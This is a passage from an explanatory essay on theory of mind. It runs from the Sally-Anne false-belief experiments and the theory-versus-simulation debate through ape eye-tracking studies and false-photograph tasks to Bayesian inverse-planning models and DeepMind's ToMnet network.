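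In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used dolls to act out a simpler version, the Sally-Anne story. They tested 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing children (most about four years old). All the children remembered where the marble had been and knew where it was now. About 85% of the typically developing children and 86% of those with Down's syndrome said that Sally would look in the basket. Only 4 of the 20 autistic children did, although their average mental age was the highest of the three groups. Baron-Cohen and his colleagues concluded that autism involves a specific difficulty in representing what others believe.

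A child who gives the wrong answer may still understand false belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child also has to follow two characters through a story, realise what Sally could not have seen and remember two locations. The youngest children may find all of this too much.

### Theory or simulation

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people predict one another. On the theory account, which Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended in 1992, people rely on a body of knowledge about minds, mostly knowledge they could not put into words. For example, they know that people look for what they want where they think it is. An observer combines such generalisations with facts about the case, such as that Sally was out of the room, to infer what she will do. In this theory, beliefs and desires are unobservable things that explain what we observe, like electrons in physics.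 On this view, children start to pass false-belief tests at about four because they replace a cruder theory with a better one.

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the simulation account in 1986. On this account, an observer imagines having the target's beliefs and desires and works out what she would then decide, as in the example of Frank outside the café. Gordon describes this as a procedure rather than a body of general information. The observer needs no generalisations about how people decide, because she relies on her own decision-making.

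One of the simulation theorists' favourite examples comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two travellers share a limousine and reach the airport half an hour after their planes were due to leave. One plane left on time, and the other was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. When asked which traveller would be more upset, 96% of people chose the one who had missed his plane by five minutes. They seem more likely to have imagined being in his place than to have applied a law about near misses, though a theory theorist can always add such a law.

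Simulation needs a careful definition to be a real alternative to theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Lisa, who sees a yellow banana, and Rosanna, who pictures one by reasoning from a detailed knowledge of how vision works. Rosanna's image resembles Lisa's experience, but she used a theory to produce it, so resemblance is not enough. Reusing one's own visual system is not enough either, since someone could use it to picture the Golden Gate Bridge, which would not resemble what Lisa sees. Under one definition, therefore, an observer's state simulates a target's state if both are mental states, they resemble each other in significant respects, and the observer's state comes from reusing the type of mechanism that produced the target's.

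On this definition, only something with mental states can simulate a mind. The observer needs its own decision-making process and the ability to pretend, though it does not have to share Sally's belief. Some machines run their own policy on another agent's inputs, but they would be simulating in this sense only if their states counted as mental. On the theory account, an observer needs only general knowledge about minds and some way of drawing conclusions from it. It does not need to want anything. But we would normally say that someone who knows a theory believes it, so an observer without beliefs could apply a theory only if it could store and use information without believing it.

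Dennett doubted that simulation was a real alternative to using a theory. *Simulation Theory*, an encyclopedia article, recounts his 1987 objection. If we pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what we imagine happening next depends on how much physics we know, and Dennett saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. The philosopher Alvin Goldman replied that we already have the right kind of process inside us to simulate another person, and can run it without knowing how it works. This is a good reply for people predicting people, but an observer whose own decisions come about in a very different way would need a theory, or something like one, to correct for the difference.

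Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese argued in 1998 that monkeys' brains contain a simple form of simulation. Mirror neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps to control movement, fire both when a monkey grasps a piece of food and when it sees someone else grasp one. Similarly, when people watch a hand grasp something, the muscles they would use for the same movement become more excitable. Gallese and Goldman suggested that the observer's brain uses this matching activity to work backwards from an action to its goal. Herschbach objects in *Mirroring versus simulation* that such matching does not by itself amount to simulation. Even if Gallese and Goldman are right, recognising that someone is reaching for food is much simpler than predicting that she will look in the wrong box.

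### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Researchers cannot ask a chimpanzee where the experimenter will look for his key, so for two decades they concentrated on a simpler question, whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. The results conflicted. In experiments that Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published in 1996, chimpanzees begged for food from people with buckets over their heads, but not from people whose backs were turned. Critics replied that wild chimpanzees compete for food more often than they ask for it. Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) then let a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one into an enclosure from opposite sides. The subordinate preferred food that a barrier hid from the dominant. Reviewing this and later work, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand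 false beliefs.

Derek Penn and Povinelli argued in 2007 that even the experiments on seeing gave no evidence that animals understand what others see. A subordinate can tell what the dominant sees only from things it can observe, such as the direction of his head and the position of the barrier. It could do equally well by following a behaviour rule, such as that food is safe to take when something solid stands between the food and the dominant's eyes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accepted that tracking lines of gaze is sophisticated, but called it behaviour-reading. The objection applies to almost any experiment of this kind, because an animal always has to infer a mental state from something observable.

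*Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) proposed an experiment to test whether chimpanzees understand what others can see or only follow learned rules about behaviour. Chimpanzees would first try on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that look the same from outside except for the colour of their frames. They would then meet a person wearing one of the pairs. Since they would never have watched anyone behave in these goggles, they could not have learned a rule about how wearers act. If they responded differently depending on which pair the person wore, they would have to be drawing on what they could see when they wore the goggles themselves.

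In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried a new kind of false-belief test on apes, tracking their eyes while they watched films. In one film a person in a gorilla costume, "King Kong", hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. While the man is away fetching a stick, Kong moves to the other haystack and then leaves altogether. The man comes back to beat the haystack where he thinks Kong is. Because Kong has gone, the apes' own knowledge of where he is gives them no reason to favour either haystack. When the researchers pooled this experiment with a similar one about a stone and two boxes, they found that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked in anticipation towards where the man wrongly believed his target was. Human infants had taken much the same kind of test, as the title of Bugnyar (2017), *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, indicates.

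Heyes replied that low-level processes not specific to minds could produce such looks, and that the looks also fit the rule that people search where they last saw something. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues answered with a version of the goggles test in 2019. Some apes became familiar with an opaque barrier, and others with one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man stood behind such a barrier while the object he wanted changed places. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier expected him to search in the old place.

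Both groups saw the same film, so the man's behaviour cannot explain the difference between them. The apes seem to have predicted his actions from what they themselves had been able to see, which is close to what simulation theorists have in mind. A sceptic can still explain each result separately by a rule about behaviour. The philosopher Kristin Andrews had argued in 2005 that an animal in the goggles test might learn only what individuals can and cannot do while wearing the goggles, and the same could hold for the barriers. But the sceptic needs more of these rules as the experiments become more varied, so by Bennett's standard of relative complexity the balance has shifted towards the view that apes represent something about what others see.

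Whether apes represent beliefs is less certain. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017), a person tried to open a box that no longer held the object he had put there. The apes could unlock either that box or the one the object was now in, and their choices depended on whether he had seen the object move. This is useful evidence that apes represent beliefs, because it does not rely on where they look. But the apes may have registered only that he had missed something, without representing where he thought the object was.

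Measures based on looking have also had problems with human infants. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, repeated with 160 two-year-olds the experiment on which Krupenye and colleagues had modelled theirs. Only about half the children looked to the right place even when they did not have to take anyone's belief into account. A measure that fails in these easy cases can't show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs, and its failure is a reason for caution about apes' glances too.

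### False photographs

In 1990 the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik devised a test in which a photograph, rather than a belief, is out of date. A child watches someone take an instant photograph of a toy. While the picture develops, someone moves the toy, and the child has to say where it is in the photograph. The task makes nearly the same demands as the Sally-Anne story, because the child must remember the old location, ignore the current one and answer according to a representation that no longer matches the world. Unlike that story, it doesn't involve anyone's mind.

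Three-year-olds find photographs at least as hard as beliefs, which suggests that their trouble with Sally is partly general. Autistic children mostly pass the photograph test, including many who fail with beliefs, so their difficulty cannot be with memory or with outdated representations in general. The photograph is an imperfect control because it is not really false. It correctly shows where the toy was, whereas Sally's belief is about where the marble is now. Some researchers therefore prefer a signpost that points the wrong way, because it misrepresents the present.

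Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher used the comparison in a 2003 brain-scanning study, in which adults read short stories about either false beliefs or outdated photographs. The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responded more to the stories about beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) summarise later studies in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, before giving photograph tasks to language models. Those studies found that the region also responds more to false beliefs than to misleading maps and signs, and that its pattern of activity reflects which situation a character has in mind, whether or not the character is right.

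The usual interpretation is that people have brain machinery specialised for thinking about minds. But nearby or overlapping parts of the same region also respond when people have to redirect their attention, which complicates this interpretation. Even if people do use specialised machinery, the task may not require it, since an observer that handled beliefs, photographs and signposts in the same way could give the same answers.

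### Understanding feelings without sharing them

Psychopathy, a disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt, seems to separate understanding people's thoughts from sharing their feelings more sharply than the money game in the brain scanner did. In 1996 James Blair and colleagues gave psychopathic prisoners stories about lies, bluffs and misunderstandings and asked why the characters had said what they said. The psychopathic men explained the characters' thoughts as well as other prisoners did. The following year, Blair's group showed prisoners pictures and measured tiny changes in sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. The psychopathic men reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but just as much to threatening ones.

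In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues found that boys with psychopathic tendencies had no trouble working out what others thought, but said they would care less about hurting someone. Autistic boys reported as much concern as their peers, but had trouble working out what others thought.

These studies make the separation look cleaner than it is. Blair's stories were mainly about thoughts and intentions, and when Amy Dawel and colleagues combined many studies in 2012, they found that psychopathic people are somewhat worse at recognising emotions in faces and voices. So they may understand beliefs normally and feelings a little less well. They may also be able to share feelings but usually not do so. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. Brain regions involved in the offenders' own experience of touch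 and pain responded more weakly than in other men, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt.

People born unable to feel pain are a stronger case, since they can never have shared the state. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) showed twelve of them pictures of faces in pain, and they judged how much pain each person felt about as well as other people did. They did worse with films of accidents that didn't show the victim's face or include a cry, and tended to underestimate how much the injury hurt. So they could recognise pain from its outward signs but had more difficulty estimating it from the situation alone, much as de Vignemont and Singer suggested of an observer who has never had vertigo. However, they had experienced fear, sadness and other unpleasant feelings.

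## Inferring beliefs and desires by inverse planning, 2009 to 2017

If people predict one another by applying a theory, it should be possible to write that theory as a program. Rebecca Saxe, whose brain-scanning studies had compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, did this with the cognitive scientists Chris Baker and Joshua Tenenbaum. Their program describes how a roughly rational agent chooses its actions, given what it believes and wants. To interpret someone's behaviour, it runs this description backwards and works out which beliefs and desires would have produced that behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this to vision, in which the visual system has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of what a graphics program does.

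The 2009 version inferred only goals. People watched a dot move through a maze and rated which of three marked places it was heading for. When the dot went the long way round a wall, despite a gap that offered a short cut to place B, they doubted that it was going to B. The program also gave B a low probability, because its planner would probably have sent an agent heading for B through the gap. This version assumed that every agent knew the whole maze, so it could not represent a false belief. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) added beliefs to the model.

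### Running a planner backwards

The program has to infer beliefs and desires together, because many pairs of them can explain the same behaviour, as with the man who leaves his umbrella at home. It weighs such pairs using Bayes' rule:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief) × P(desire)

The last two terms are the priors, the probabilities of each belief and each desire before the agent acted. The term before them is the probability that someone with that belief and desire would act as the agent did. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the right-hand side for every pair of belief and desire, then divides by the total so the probabilities add up to 1.

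A planner supplies the probability of the actions. It works out the expected value of each available action, which is the reward the agent can expect from it minus the cost of the steps involved, and then applies a second rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected value)

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always takes the best option. Suppose one of two actions is worth 2.2 units more than the other. With β = 1 the agent takes the better one about 90% of the time, and with β = 0.5 about 75%. A low β therefore weakens any conclusion about what the agent wants, since a surprising move may be a mistake.

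### The student and the food trucks

Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, visit a campus with only two parking spots. A hungry student leaves her office and sees the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but a building hides the other spot. She walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Which food does she like best?

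Some invented probabilities show how the calculation goes. Before she moves, let there be an even chance that she prefers one of the trucks that might be hidden. If she does, she walks past the Korean truck with probability 0.9, and if she doesn't, with probability 0.1. Once she has walked past, the probability that she prefers a hidden truck is

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

With β halved, the two chances would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the answer would be only 0.75.

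So far nothing favours Mexican over Lebanese food, so each gets a probability of 0.45, and Korean gets the remaining 0.1. Then she sees the Lebanese truck and turns back. The probability of her doing that is, say, 0.9 if Korean is her favourite, 0.1 if Lebanese is, and 0.5 if Mexican is, since she then has to settle for one of the other two. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities and dividing by the total gives 0.25 for Korean, 0.125 for Lebanese and 0.625 for Mexican, so her most likely favourite is the truck that isn't on campus.

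This simplified calculation leaves out her beliefs. If she had been sure the hidden spot was empty, she would have had no reason to look, however much she wanted Mexican food. The full program therefore models what she might have expected to find there, what she can see from each square of the map, and how what she sees should change her beliefs. It infers that she wanted Mexican food and wrongly thought the Mexican truck was probably round the corner. People who watched the animation drew the same conclusion.

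### How closely the program matched people

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested the program on 73 variations of this story in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what she had expected to find in the hidden spot. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the student's path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew which carts she liked best, and that her two favourites might be closed. On one path, she sees what is in the north, goes to look in the west, then returns to the north and eats there. Most people concluded that her favourite cart was in the west but closed, and that her second choice was in the north. If she had found her least favourite cart in the west, she would have gone on to look in the east.

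The researchers compared the full program with three simpler ones. The table gives the correlation between each program's answers and people's average ratings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Program | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the student knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
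| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The program in the bottom row uses behaviour rules, such as that someone moving towards a thing probably wants it. It matched people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full program did, so that result alone gives no reason to think that people were reasoning about a mind. The case for the full program is that it succeeded with all three kinds of judgement. To make the behaviour rules work, the researchers had to fit ten weights to people's answers in the first experiment and another 48 in the second, whereas the full program used the same principles in both.

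The figure of 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks. The stories fell into seven types, such as going straight to the nearest truck or looking round the corner and coming back. People's ratings of desires differed mainly between types, and the program predicted those differences well. It predicted almost none of the variation within a type, though there was little to predict. Matching people's answers also doesn't show that people reach their answers by the same calculation, and Baker and colleagues did not claim that they do.

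### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers had already developed a close relative of this method. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that sets how much each outcome is worth, and a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on it in 2000. It is useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify, and when a machine should outperform the person demonstrating. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), early versions looked for the reward function that made the observed behaviour score higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. A version from 2008 that assumes the exponential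 rule has mostly replaced them.

Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function, which corresponds to a desire, while the food-truck program infers both desires and beliefs. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that inverse planning also models the thinking that leads from rewards to actions.

### Computing cost and hand-written assumptions

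The program has to work out a plan for every combination of belief and desire that it considers. The 2011 version allowed seven possible reward values for each truck, which gives 7³ = 343 combinations of desires for three trucks, not counting beliefs. Ten trucks would give more than 280 million. Finding the best plan with incomplete information is also intractable in general, although approximate methods work on some very large problems.

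Some newer systems use a language model to avoid part of this work. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used one to estimate how likely each action would be given a goal and a belief, then combined the estimates with Bayes' rule. Their system answered 81.3% of questions about someone searching a flat for household objects correctly, compared with 93.0% for people. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot's language model predicts what its human partner would do under each possible goal and compares this with what the partner did, which avoids computing the best plan for each goal. But the description of how agents choose, which anyone could read in the food-truck program, is then hidden in the weights of a trained network.

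Programmers also have to supply the map, what the student can see from each square, the cost of a step, and a list of possible beliefs and desires. The program cannot infer that she went back to the Korean truck to meet a friend, because that desire is not on the list. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, including Saxe and Tenenbaum, make the related criticism that every model of this kind describes one agent in one task, whereas a theory of mind should apply to any situation. They propose memo, a programming language with words such as "thinks", "wants" and "knows", in which a programmer can quickly write a new model for each situation.

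The hand-written assumptions work very well when they are right. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places by nearly the shortest route. Given the whole route, a hand-written Bayesian observer picked the right destination 93.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a neural network trained on examples. Halfway along the route, the network was slightly ahead, at 36.3% to 34.8%. The hand-written observer had a great advantage because its rule for how people walk closely matched the one used to generate the routes. Researchers have no such rule for real pedestrians, which is one reason to learn the model of the agent from data instead, as Rabinowitz and colleagues set out to do.

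### Agents who are not rational

The exponential rule allows for random slips, but people also repeat the same mistakes. In some of the food-truck stories, the student took a longer route than she needed to, whatever she believed or wanted. In 2011, the program made most of its largest errors on these stories. The 2017 analysis left out five stories with no rational explanation, so its correlations don't measure how well the program handles agents who plan badly.

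*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who looks only a few steps ahead and takes a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off. An observer that assumes she is rational apart from random slips will conclude that she values the two rewards about equally. In simulations, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality harmed such inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a very slight error about how people choose can lead to a very large error about what they want.

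Armstrong and Mindermann proved that watching people for longer is not enough by itself to find the right model of their irrationality. Suppose the student always eats at the Korean truck. She may like Korean food and plan well, or she may hate it and plan in a way that always gets her what she likes least. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring the simpler one doesn't help, because the second is only slightly longer than the first. It adds a short instruction to reverse the planner and another to reverse every reward. An even simpler explanation is that she has no preferences and follows a fixed rule about where to walk. To rule out these alternatives, an observer must assume something that behaviour cannot show, such as that people mostly do what gets them what they want. Dennett's intentional stance starts from much the same assumption.

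An observer that only has to predict what the student will do can ignore this problem, because the rival explanations all predict the same actions. But a machine that is supposed to buy her lunch must determine whether she likes Korean food.

A program can also accurately model how observers interpret agents even if it is wrong about the agents themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may think others are more rational than they are, which would explain why experiments that reveal irrational choices are so surprising.

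### The symbol for a desire

In the 2011 program, the student's desire for Mexican food is a number between −20 and 100, the reward for eating at the Mexican truck. The number does some of what a desire does, since the planner combines it with a belief about where the truck is to produce steps toward it, and lowering the number enough makes the steps lead elsewhere. But it is the simulated student who takes these steps. The program itself only outputs ratings and does nothing to obtain Mexican food for itself or anyone else. If desiring something means being disposed to bring it about, the program has no desire for Mexican food. The number is about food only because the programmers interpret it that way.

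The observer in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) comes closer to having a goal. It moves around a grid to find the wizard who holds an amulet, then heads for its own target square. It can check the wizards one by one, or watch other agents and infer what they want and know. Its own goal determines where it tries to go, while the goals it infers for others affect its route only by helping it work out where the amulet might be. Whether a symbol represents the observer's own goal or someone else's therefore depends on how the rest of the program uses it. This doesn't settle whether the observer's own goal amounts to a desire, and the same question applies to a thermostat's set temperature.

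The memo language builds in the same separation for beliefs, so a program can model a belief without treating it as true. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, Zoe is looking for Ali and has to guess which bar he is in. When the program works out her choice, "Ali's bar" means the bar where she thinks he is. If she is wrong, the program sends her to the wrong bar while still recording where he really is. The language rejects a program in which she goes straight to Ali's actual bar without knowing where it is.

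Baker and colleagues suggested in 2009 that people interpret others' actions by running in reverse the same mental machinery they use to plan their own. The food-truck program also has a planner, but never uses it to choose its own actions. It models desires without needing any of its own, a possibility that simulation theory had left open.

The claim that the program has no beliefs is harder to defend, because when it works out where the hidden carts are, it reaches a conclusion about the world as well as the student's mind. On Dennett's view, there is still little reason to say it has beliefs, because it answers only one kind of question. On theories that require a belief to guide its owner's actions, the conclusion about the carts doesn't count as a belief either, because it leads only to a rating.

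## ToMnet, 2018, a network that learns to model agents

The food-truck program can interpret the student's behavior only because its programmers wrote down how people choose. Rabinowitz and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wanted a program that would learn this itself. Their network, ToMnet, starts with random weights and no description of how agents make decisions. It learns from the behavior of many simple artificial agents to predict what each will do next.

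### Learning from many agents

The agents move around 11-by-11 grids that contain walls and coloured objects. They differ in which object they prefer, how far they can see and how they choose their moves. An episode is one run through a grid, and it ends when the agent reaches an object or runs out of time.

For each training example, the researchers picked one agent and gave ToMnet recordings of some of its past episodes, each in a different grid. They then put the same agent in a new grid and had ToMnet predict its behavior there. In some experiments, they first showed ToMnet the agent's opening moves in the new grid. ToMnet received the whole grid and every move as input, but not the agent's rewards, its program or any label identifying it.

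The next example usually involved a different agent, so ToMnet could not do well by learning the habits of just one. It had to learn what the agents had in common and how to pick up, from a few episodes, what was distinctive about the current agent. This kind of training, called meta-learning, makes a system better at learning about new cases. The researchers tested ToMnet on agents it had never encountered.

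ToMnet takes a long time to train, but once trained, it models a new agent in a single pass through the network, without planning repeatedly as the food-truck program does.

### Three connected networks

ToMnet consists of three networks. The character net, f, reads each past episode and turns it into a short list of numbers. Adding these lists together gives the character embedding, which stands for what is stable about the agent:

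e_char = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode N)

In most of the experiments this was only two or eight numbers long. The mental-state net, g, reads the current episode up to the latest move, along with the character embedding:

e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char)

Its output is meant to capture what changes from moment to moment, such as what the agent has seen so far. It is much larger, with 32 numbers for each square of the grid, or 3,872 in all. Finally, the prediction net, h, combines both embeddings with the present state of the grid, x:

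P(next move) = h(x, e_char, e_mental)

The prediction net also estimates which objects the agent will reach by the end of the episode and which squares it will visit. The forecast of squares, called a successor representation, gives less weight to squares the agent will reach later. A square reached in t steps counts γ^t as much as the present one, where γ is a number below 1. ToMnet makes this forecast for three values of γ. With γ = 0.5, a square reached in ten steps counts about a thousandth as much as the present one, and with γ = 0.99 it counts about nine tenths as much.

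Training adjusts the three networks together to reduce the summed loss on all these predictions. It uses no correct character embeddings as targets, so the embeddings come to carry information about an agent only because this improves the predictions. The names "character" and "mental state" therefore describe which recordings each network receives and what the researchers hoped it would extract.

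Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish a general theory of mind from an agent-specific one. The general theory is in the weights, which stay the same for every agent after training, and it acts as a prior. The agent-specific theory is in the embeddings, which ToMnet computes for each agent, and it corresponds to a posterior, the expectations after taking the evidence into account. When there are no past episodes, the character embedding is all zeros and ToMnet relies on its general theory alone.

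### Random agents

The first agents had no goals. Each chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities, whatever the grid looked like. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how even they are. With α = 0.01, nearly every agent takes one action almost all the time, and with α = 3 most agents mix all five.

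Suppose an observer knows α and sees an agent move left once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its next move is also to the left is

(1 + α) ÷ (1 + 5α)

The observer predicts as if it had already seen each of the five actions α times. After one move to the left, it gives another a probability of 1.01 ÷ 1.05, or 0.96, if α = 0.01. If α = 3, the probability is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25, only slightly above the 0.2 it would have given before seeing any actions. Five moves to the left in a row would raise these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.40.

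Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each of several populations with different values of α. Nobody gave the networks the formula, but their predictions came close to the formula's because they were trained to minimize average loss. In the population with α = 0.01, agents that have moved left once do so again 96% of the time, so a network gets the lowest average loss by outputting 0.96 in such cases. Each ToMnet predicted new agents best when they came from the population it had trained on.

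Another ToMnet, trained on a mixture of the two extreme populations, learned to infer which one an agent came from. If half the agents come from each, two identical moves raise the probability that an agent belongs to the predictable population to about 79%, while two different moves reduce it to about 5%. An ideal observer therefore uses the same moves to infer both what kind of agent it is observing and what that individual is like, and ToMnet's predictions approximated this too.

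The researchers considered this result unsurprising because earlier work had shown that networks can learn to approximate Bayesian inference. It also has little to do with minds, since these agents have no desires and an observer can predict them well by counting their past moves. ToMnet's two-number embedding reflected such a count, with agents spread in different directions according to their most frequent action.

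### Agents with preferences

The agents in the second experiment did have preferences. Each grid contained four objects, and reaching any of them ended the episode. Every agent had its own rewards for the four, drawn so that one object was usually worth far more to it than the others. An agent lost 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The agents could see the whole grid and calculated the best route.

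Given one complete past episode, ToMnet could predict an agent's first move in a new grid, the object it would end up at and roughly the route it would take. In a harder version, ToMnet was given only a single move from each of up to ten past episodes. One move gives some evidence of a preference, because it brings the agent closer to some objects and further from others, and ToMnet's predictions improved with more moves. Even with no past moves, its predictions were better than chance. It predicted that agents would move out of corners, and that an agent walled in with one object would take it, whichever object it was. The latter holds for every agent in the population, because taking any object stops the agent from losing more points.

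The researchers then raised the penalty for each move from 0.01 to 0.5 for 20% of the agents. An ordinary agent will walk ten steps to an object worth 1, because it ends up with 0.9. An agent with the higher penalty would end up with −4, so it would do better to take a worthless object two steps away and lose only 1. One past episode was often enough for ToMnet to tell the two kinds of agent apart. When an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to the orange object again from anywhere in a new grid. When an agent had taken the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever object was nearby. A short walk to a green object is weak evidence that the agent prefers green, since an agent with the higher penalty would have done the same.

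An inverse planner would handle this case by estimating a reward and a cost. ToMnet was not trained to infer either, but when the researchers plotted its two-number embeddings of 100 agents and coloured each point by the agent's true favourite, the colours separated clearly, with unobserved agents in the middle. The preferences were just as easy to read from a ToMnet trained only to predict the next move, so the separation did not depend on training the network to predict which object each agent would reach, a task almost equivalent to inferring preferences.

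The plot was easy to interpret partly because two numbers can encode little besides an agent's favourite, and partly because the researchers already knew each agent's favourite. Someone without that knowledge would have seen clusters of points and had to find out what they meant.

### Agents that were themselves networks

In the third experiment, the targets were also neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning. They earned one reward for reaching a "subgoal" square and another for then reaching their preferred object. Some were blind and received only their own last action and reward, which they could remember. A second kind could see the 5 by 5 block of squares around them but had no memory. A third kind had both sight and memory.

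The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents (ten networks of each kind, each with four possible favourite objects) and tested it on another 120. They produced the four preferences by swapping the object colours in a trained network's input, so each set contained only 30 separately trained networks, and the figure of 120 slightly overstates the variety of agents.

These agents' behaviour depended on both their character and what they had already done in the current episode, so ToMnet needed all three of its parts. The table gives its average loss on the test agents, where lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all five actions would give a loss of 1.61 for the next action.

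| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| With mental-state net | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| With both, mental-state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| With both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 |

For the last two rows, the researchers shuffled embeddings between agents, so ToMnet predicted each agent's behavior using an embedding computed for another. This is an intervention on the network's activations. With the wrong character embedding, ToMnet predicted actions slightly worse than random guessing, so the prediction net clearly relies on that embedding. But shuffling replaces the whole embedding at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from losing information about the agent's preference and how much from losing information about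 its eyesight or memory.

ToMnet also adjusted its predictions to the kind of agent. Given past episodes, it predicted that a blind agent would continue until it hit a wall, then turn; that an agent with sight but no memory would take objects as it found them; and that an agent with both sight and memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

The researchers could not at first make sense of the eight-number embeddings in this experiment. They then added a penalty to the loss for every bit of information the embeddings carried, which pushed the network to keep only useful information. Four of the eight numbers stopped varying between agents, two separated the three kinds of agent, and two separated the preferred objects. For blind agents, the numbers for the preferred object stayed at their default values. An agent that cannot see the objects behaves the same way whichever one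 it would be rewarded for, so its behaviour gives no evidence of a preference.

The agents with sight but no memory formed two clusters, though Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known there were two types. They compared ToMnet's predictions for an agent at the centre of each cluster and found that one type explored clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The agents had learned to follow either the right-hand or the left-hand wall, the two classic ways of getting around a maze without remembering it.

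Nothing in ToMnet's training method is specific to minds. Its embedding records an agent's habit of keeping to the left-hand wall alongside its preferences and eyesight, because the habit helps to predict the agent, even though we can describe it without mentioning beliefs or desires. Four months later, *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) went further. It adapted the design to deterministic machines that turn inputs into outputs, and judged what the network had learned about each machine purely by how well it predicted the machine's behaviour.

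An advantage of this generality is that ToMnet, unlike the hand-written planner, does not assume that agents are roughly rational. The agents it learned to predict in the third experiment were competent but not optimal. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that some researchers expect networks of this kind to pick up people's irrational tendencies without anyone having to describe them.

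### Modelling a preference without having it

ToMnet does not act in the grid world. Its loss depends only on how accurately it predicts other agents' behavior, so a correct prediction counts the same whether an agent goes to the pink object or the blue one. A system can therefore learn to model a preference for an object without sharing it, which settles the narrow question for preferences this simple.

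The food-truck program had shown that software can model desires it does not have, but its programmers had given it a planner and a symbol for each desire. ToMnet started with neither. It may have developed something like a planner in its weights, since it has to predict routes around walls it has never seen before, but these experiments did not test for one. It has no decision-making of its own to reuse, so if it resembles either account of how people predict one another, it is the theory account, though any theory it learned is in a form nobody can read.

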